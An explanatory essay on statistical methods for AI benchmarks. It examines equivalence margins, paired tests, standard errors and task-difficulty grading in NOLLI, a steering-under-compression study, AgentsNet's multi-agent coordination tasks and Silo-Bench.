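*NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) used an equivalence test to check whether language models solve logic puzzles equally well in English and Korean. Eight of the benchmark's 15 puzzle types are direct translations, with 2,400 puzzles in each language. The team adjusted the puzzles until a reference model scored within 10 points of 75%, 50% and 25% at the three difficulty levels, and used the same 10 points as the equivalence margin.

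English scores minus Korean scores ranged from −2.7 to +5.0 points across 12 models, and all 12 passed the equivalence test after Holm's correction. Choi and colleagues were right to exclude three models with overall scores below 3%, because a model that solves almost nothing in either language would pass easily and provide no evidence about the effect of language.

The 10-point margin is hard to defend as the threshold below which a difference is too small to matter. It reflects how precisely the team could set the difficulty of the puzzles, and smaller differences can still be important. In English, the best model scored 83.4% and the third-best 75.8%, a gap of only 7.6 points. Solar-100B scored 14.7% in English, so a 10-point drop would remove about two-thirds of its correct answers.

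In a recalculation from the published scores, ten of the 12 models would also show equivalence within a narrower margin of 5 points, before any correction for multiple tests. The exceptions are DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B, whose gaps are 5.0 and 4.8 points.

On three puzzle types, the English and Korean versions came from the same underlying puzzles, so Choi and colleagues could also run paired tests. Four models had significant differences of 2.4 to 4.8 points, all within the margin. These could be real effects that are negligible by the study's standard, or they could be partly due to chance, since the smallest of the 12 p-values was 0.01 and none would remain significant after Holm's correction.

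The analysis combines the three difficulty levels, so it doesn't show whether the language gap stays the same as puzzles get harder. Showing that would require an equivalence test of the change in the gap for each model. The claim that none of the 12 gaps changes would require all 12 tests to succeed, so no correction for multiple tests would be necessary. But even if every true change were zero, independent tests with 80% power each would all succeed only about 7% of the time.

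### A rule with an "inconclusive" label

In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) applied an equivalence test to a quantity with the same structure as a change in the gap. Activation steering alters a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations, for example to make its writing more positive. Steering can also make the model worse at other things. They measured how much it reduced accuracy on mathematics problems, then subtracted the drop in the original model from the drop in a compressed version.

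They set a margin of 3 points before collecting data. They labeled a result "Equivalent" if the 90% interval lay within the margin, "Meaningfully Worse" if it lay entirely above +3 points, and "Inconclusive" otherwise.

| Model | Change in cost with 8-bit compression (90% interval) | Change in cost with 4-bit compression (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.1 (−3.9 to 1.6) | 1.4 (−1.6 to 4.3) |
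| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.2 (−3.9 to 6.3) | 1.2 (−5.5 to 7.9) |
| Mistral-7B | −2.4 (−7.0 to 2.2) | −8.0 (−13.5 to −2.4) |
| All three | −1.0 (−2.6 to 0.7) | −1.7 (−6.7 to 3.3) |

Every single-model result and the combined 4-bit result are inconclusive. Only the combined 8-bit result is labeled "Equivalent". A conventional report would probably have said that compression had no significant effect in seven of the eight comparisons, which would have hidden that most of those seven are inconclusive.

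The rule also has no label for a meaningfully smaller loss of accuracy. The 4-bit Mistral interval excludes zero and lies almost entirely below −3 points, but it would still be "Inconclusive" if it were much narrower. Three-sided testing would avoid this problem. The smaller loss may also be partly a floor effect, as Bhandari and Wade acknowledge. Compression alone reduced Mistral's accuracy from 54% to 35%, which left less accuracy for steering to reduce.

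The "Equivalent" label depends on which models the claim covers. The published intervals imply that the combined 8-bit interval extends 1.645 standard errors to either side. That multiplier is defensible for a claim about these three models. For a claim about models in general, three models leave only two degrees of freedom, so the multiplier rises to 2.92. The interval would then run from about −3.9 to +2.0 points, which is inconclusive. Bhandari and Wade call their result descriptive and reserve the formal test for a planned set of 12 combinations of model and behaviour.

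## A worked case: coordination tasks on networks of agents

System size can also mean the number of agents that work together. *AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tests networks of language-model agents on five coordination problems from distributed computing theory. It is a good worked example because the tasks have a theoretical grade of difficulty, the networks come in several sizes and the tables include standard errors. The ten models date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones have overtaken them, so their scores only illustrate the method here.

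### Five tasks graded by theory

All the agents in a network are copies of one model. Each is given the number of agents in the network but can send messages only to its neighbours. The agents all send messages at the same time and read the replies in the next round. After a fixed number of rounds they give their final answers, and the run counts as a success only if the answers together solve the problem.

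Such problems differ in round complexity, which is how the number of rounds an algorithm needs grows with the network. For leader election and consensus, the lower bound grows with the diameter *D*, the number of links between the two agents furthest apart, because information crosses one link per round. The paper calls these tasks global. The other three are local, with a lower bound of log\* *n* for *n* agents. This is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm to get from *n* to 1 or less. It is 3 for 16 agents (16 → 4 → 2 → 1) and only 4 for 65,536.

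| Task | What the agents have to do | Lower bound grows with | Rounds allowed | Average score of the ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring | Choose groups so that no neighbours share one | log\* *n* | 4, 5 or 6 | 33% |
| Matching | Pair up until no two unpaired agents are neighbours | log\* *n* | 4, 5 or 6 | 38% |
| Vertex cover | Pick coordinators so that every link has one at an end, with none to spare | log\* *n* | 4, 5 or 6 | 30% |
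| Leader election | Have exactly one agent say it is the leader | *D* | 2*D* + 1 | 74% |
| Consensus | All answer 0 or all answer 1 | *D* | 2*D* + 1 | 90% |

The design has 27 networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents. Each size has three small-world networks (tight clusters with short paths between them), three scale-free networks (a few hubs with many links) and three Delaunay networks (links between agents that are close together on a map).

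### Two tasks with nearly the same score

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, scored 75% on matching with a standard error of 5 points, and 73% on vertex cover with a standard error of 6 points. The difference of 2 points has a standard error of √(5² + 6²), or 7.8 points, so the p-value is about 0.80.

These results don't establish that the two tasks are equally hard for this model, even though the tasks have the same theoretical grade. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −13 to +17 points. The comparison had 80% power only for differences of 22 points or more, and it could show equivalence only with a margin of at least 15 points. A study with one run per network would need about 1,200 networks for each task to detect a 5-point difference between scores near 74%.

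Both tasks use the same networks, so the results could be paired. If the correlation were 0.5, the interval would shrink to about −9 to +13 points. The published scores don't show which networks the agents solved, so the actual paired interval can't be calculated from them.

Results from other models suggest that the two tasks don't have a fixed order of difficulty. Gemini 2.0 Flash did 20 points better on matching than on vertex cover, while GPT-4.1 mini did 10 points worse. These differences are 30 points apart, with a standard error of 8. That is significant (p ≈ 0.0002), and it remains significant after correcting for the selection of this pair of models from 45 pairs.

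### When theory and scores disagree

Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 94% on the two global tasks and 70% on the three local ones, even though the global tasks are harder in theory. The 24-point difference has a standard error of under 5 points. All ten models scored higher on both global tasks than on any local task.

This is good evidence about these five tasks, but not about global and local tasks in general. With two tasks of one kind and three of the other, the smallest two-sided p-value a rank test can give is 0.20. Agreement among the ten models doesn't strengthen the general claim, since they all faced the same five tasks.

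The choice of difficulty label can reverse a conclusion about the gap between two models. Gemini 2.5 Pro led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 19 points on the local tasks and trailed by 4 on the global ones, a change of 23 points with a standard error of about 6. By round complexity, the global tasks are harder, so Gemini's lead disappears on hard tasks. But the other eight models averaged 23–31% on each local task and 70–87% on each global one, and if their pass rates define difficulty, Gemini leads only on hard tasks. Part of the change is a ceiling effect, because both models averaged above 90% on the global tasks.

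There are at least three possible reasons for the mismatch between theory and scores.

The first is the number of rounds. In networks of 16 agents, local tasks got 6 rounds and global tasks got 2*D* + 1, where *D* is the network's diameter, which gives 7 rounds for a diameter of 3 and 9 for a diameter of 4. Grötschla and colleagues found runs in which the agents agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out, so a few extra rounds could matter.

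Tasks also differ in how often agents would succeed without communicating. In the textbook version of consensus, each agent starts with a value and the group must agree on one of those values. AgentsNet gives the agents no starting values, so a rule of always answering 1 would solve the task without any messages, and the theoretical lower bound doesn't apply. If each agent had a 99% chance of choosing the same number, networks would reach consensus without messages 91% of the time on average over the three sizes, which is about what the ten models achieved with messages.

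Copies of one model often make the same choice. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) sampled each model five times in several hundred game scenarios. All five samples chose the same action in 93% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 48% for Llama-3.3-70B. This evidence is indirect because choosing an action in a game differs from choosing 0 or 1. Running AgentsNet with no message rounds would directly measure how often copies choose the same value by default.

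The same habit would lower scores on colouring, where neighbours have to differ. GPT-4.1 mini scored 99% on consensus and 5% on colouring. Only 58% of the links in its colouring runs joined agents in different groups. Choosing at random from the available groups would give at least 67%, so these agents probably tended to make the same choice as their neighbours. Sending messages doesn't always prevent this. In one Gemini 2.5 Pro run, several agents noticed that too many had chosen Group 2, and then moved to Group 3 together.

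Finally, round complexity may be a poor measure of how hard a task is for language models. The two bounds hardly differ in networks this small. With 16 agents, log\* *n* is 3 and the diameter may be 3 or 4. Round complexity also leaves out the difficulty of working out what to do with a message, which is trivial for a programmed algorithm but not for a language model.

Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, ran the same five tasks and found the opposite order of difficulty. Local tasks mostly went well. Consensus succeeded consistently only when every agent could message every other. Leader election failed at every size in small-world and scale-free networks but succeeded in medium-sized and large Delaunay ones. However, Orogat and colleagues gave the local tasks at least eight rounds, and apparently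 gave partial credit on them while scoring the global tasks as all or nothing. They also used a different model, so the reversal can't be attributed to any one of these changes. It does show that consensus can't be assumed to be easy. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), where agents wanted different things, networks of 36 agents using open-source models reached consensus in only 165 of 2,160 games.

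A better way to vary difficulty is to keep the problem the same and change the goal. *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination* (Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a local and a global version of each of three AgentsNet problems. In the local version of matching, agents can stop when no more pairs can be added. In the global version, they have to form as many pairs as the network allows. Every solution to the global version also solves the local one, so no set of answers can pass the harder test and fail the easier one. AgentsNet's comparison of consensus with colouring has no such guarantee. However, the global version of matching requires more computation as well as more communication.

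### Standard errors of zero

Gemini 2.5 Flash solved consensus and leader election every time, and AgentsNet reports a standard error of 0.00 for both scores. With one run per network, each score would represent 27 successes in 27 runs, and an exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate would start at about 87%.

The standard error of zero comes from the formula. Grötschla and colleagues calculate a standard error for each combination of task, network size and network type, and a combination may have only three runs. They then combine the nine errors for a task by adding their squares, taking the square root and dividing by nine. If all three runs in a combination succeed, their standard deviation is zero and the combination adds nothing to the task's error. Yet with a true success rate of 80%, all three runs would succeed 51% of the time.

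Calculating the error within each combination is reasonable because the design fixes the mixture of sizes and types, but three right-or-wrong results are too few to estimate a standard deviation. Some software also divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs instead of by that number minus one, which would make an error based on three runs 18% too small.

Some models had more than three runs per combination, because several task scores are 99%, and with only three runs a single failure would lower a task's score to 96%. The extra runs create a different problem, because the formula counts repeated runs on one network as independent results. As with repeated attempts at one question, this makes the calculated error too small if a model always solves some networks and never solves others.

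The interval for matching and vertex cover may therefore be too narrow. If each of Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores were only as informative as 27 independent runs, the interval for the 2-point difference would run from −21 to +25.

The paper says its small standard errors confirm that the benchmark can distinguish between models of varying capabilities, but this is true only of some pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score of 80% is significantly above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 70%, with a standard error of 2 points for each. The next two models scored 69% and 68% with the same standard errors, so the benchmark can't rank them against Claude.

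### What happens as networks grow

Each task score is an average over networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents, which can hide the effect of network size. For example, a model could score 100%, 75% and 50% on matching at the three sizes, and 80%, 75% and 70% on vertex cover. Both averages are 75%, although the model scores 20 points higher on matching than on vertex cover in the smallest networks and 20 points lower in the largest.

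AgentsNet has too few networks to test for such a pattern in one model. It has nine networks of each size, so with one run per network and success rates near 50%, the score on one task at one size has a standard error of 17 points. The change in the gap between two tasks' scores from 4 to 16 agents is calculated from four such scores, so its standard error is 33 points. The smallest change the design could detect with 80% power is 93 points.

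Grötschla and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 81 networks of 20 to 100 agents, allowing 2*D* + 1 rounds on every task. Scores fell steadily as the networks grew, and at 100 agents they were close to zero on all five tasks. The paper concludes that all the tasks become substantially harder on larger networks.

Lower scores on larger networks do mean worse performance for a user who needs the whole network to succeed. But all-or-nothing scoring penalises large networks, as it does long chains of steps, even if each agent stays equally reliable. If every agent independently has a 95% chance of doing its part correctly, the network succeeds 81% of the time with 4 agents, 44% with 16 and 0.6% with 100. Real agents affect one another's errors, so this is only a baseline. The fall in scores can't show whether individual agents got worse at coordinating, but the average share of agents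 or links in conflict at each network size could.

The scores near zero are also of little use for comparing the tasks. All five tasks look equally hard at 100 agents because their scores can't fall much further. If the 81 networks are spread evenly over nine sizes, each task has nine runs at 100 agents, and 0 successes in 9 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 34%. Since only one model was tested, the experiment also can't show whether the gap between models changes with the number of agents.

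The paper says that matching and colouring are often easier on small networks than consensus and leader election. Yet in the main results for 4 to 16 agents, the same model scored 36% on matching and 32% on colouring, compared with 85% on consensus and 69% on leader election. The paper may be referring to the smaller networks in the second experiment, where the local tasks had a different number of rounds.

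### Ten tasks per level in Silo-Bench

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses more tasks and a wider range of sizes. It splits the data for a problem among 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents, which must exchange information to find the answer. Its 30 tasks include ten at each of three levels. At Level I, one agent can collect the others' partial results, for example to find the largest number. At Level II, agents mainly need results from their neighbours in a chain. At Level III, any agent may need data from any other, as in sorting a list.

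The levels are based on how much communication the best algorithm needs. Levels I and II are equal by that measure, since both need a number of messages proportional to the number of agents. But in groups of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, an average of 62% of agents got the right answer on Level I, 35% on Level II and 12% on Level III.

Because each level has ten tasks, we can see how much tasks of the same level differ. DeepSeek's scores on Level I tasks ranged from 6% to 100%. Its lowest, on a checksum task, was below its 24% on sorting, a Level III task. With tasks as the unit of analysis, the difference between Levels I and III is 50 points, with a 95% interval from about 25 to 75. This model does better on Level I on average, but a study with one task from each level could easily find the reverse.

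To show that groups fail because of poor coordination and not because the tasks are hard, Liu and colleagues gave single agents all the data. With GPT-OSS-120B, the single agent scored about 15 points lower on Level III than on Level I, while the groups scored over 18 points lower. Liu and colleagues say this confirms that coordination failure drives the collapse.

| GPT-OSS-120B | Level I | Level III | Drop |
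|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent with all the data | 63.9% | 48.9% | 15.0 points |
| Groups | 27.4% | 8.8% | 18.6 points |
| Loss from working in a group | 36.5 points | 40.1 points | Change: 3.6 points |

The inference depends on the change of 3.6 points, for which the paper gives no standard error. By a rough calculation, with ten tasks per level, the change would be significant only if the loss from working in a group had a standard deviation below 4 points across tasks of the same level. DeepSeek's group scores had standard deviations of 33 points within Level I and 14 within Level III. The losses could vary less than the scores, but it is hard to believe they vary that much less.

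Even taken at face value, the figures don't support the conclusion. A single agent's score also drops by 15 points, so most of the groups' 18.6-point drop may reflect harder tasks. The table does support the claim that coordination lowers scores at both levels, since groups score 36 to 40 points below a single agent that has all the data.

Another table in the paper gives higher group scores for the same model, which imply a drop of about 33 points from Level I to Level III. The change would then be about 18 points, which could be significant if the losses varied between tasks by less than about 19 points. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Publishing the single-agent and group scores for each task would settle the matter.

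The measurement scale matters too. As a share of the Level I score, the single agent's drop is 23% and the groups' drop is 68%, which looks like a much stronger interaction. Liu and colleagues prefer a relative measure, the "relative coordination cost", which is the share of the single agent's score that a group loses. At 100 agents this measure is 50% on Level I and 100% on Level III, but both losses are 10 points, from 20% to 10% on Level I and from 10% to zero on Level III.

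The paper also says that complexity and the number of agents "interact multiplicatively". If their effects multiplied, adding agents would remove the same share of the score at every level. From 2 to 20 agents, DeepSeek kept 77% of its Level I score but 16% of its Level III score, so the combined effect was stronger than multiplication. Measured in points, Level III lost more than Level I from 2 to 20 agents (31 against 19) but less from 2 to 100 agents (36 against 44). The Level III score had reached zero by 50 agents and could fall no further.

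In Silo-Bench, the total amount of data grows with the number of agents. The data per agent is constant, so 100 agents have 50 times as much to process as two. Larger problems are harder even without coordination: GPT-OSS-120B, working alone on all the data, fell from 97% to 20% on Level I as the problems grew. To isolate the effect of the number of agents, a study would have to divide the same problem among 2, 10 and 100 of them.
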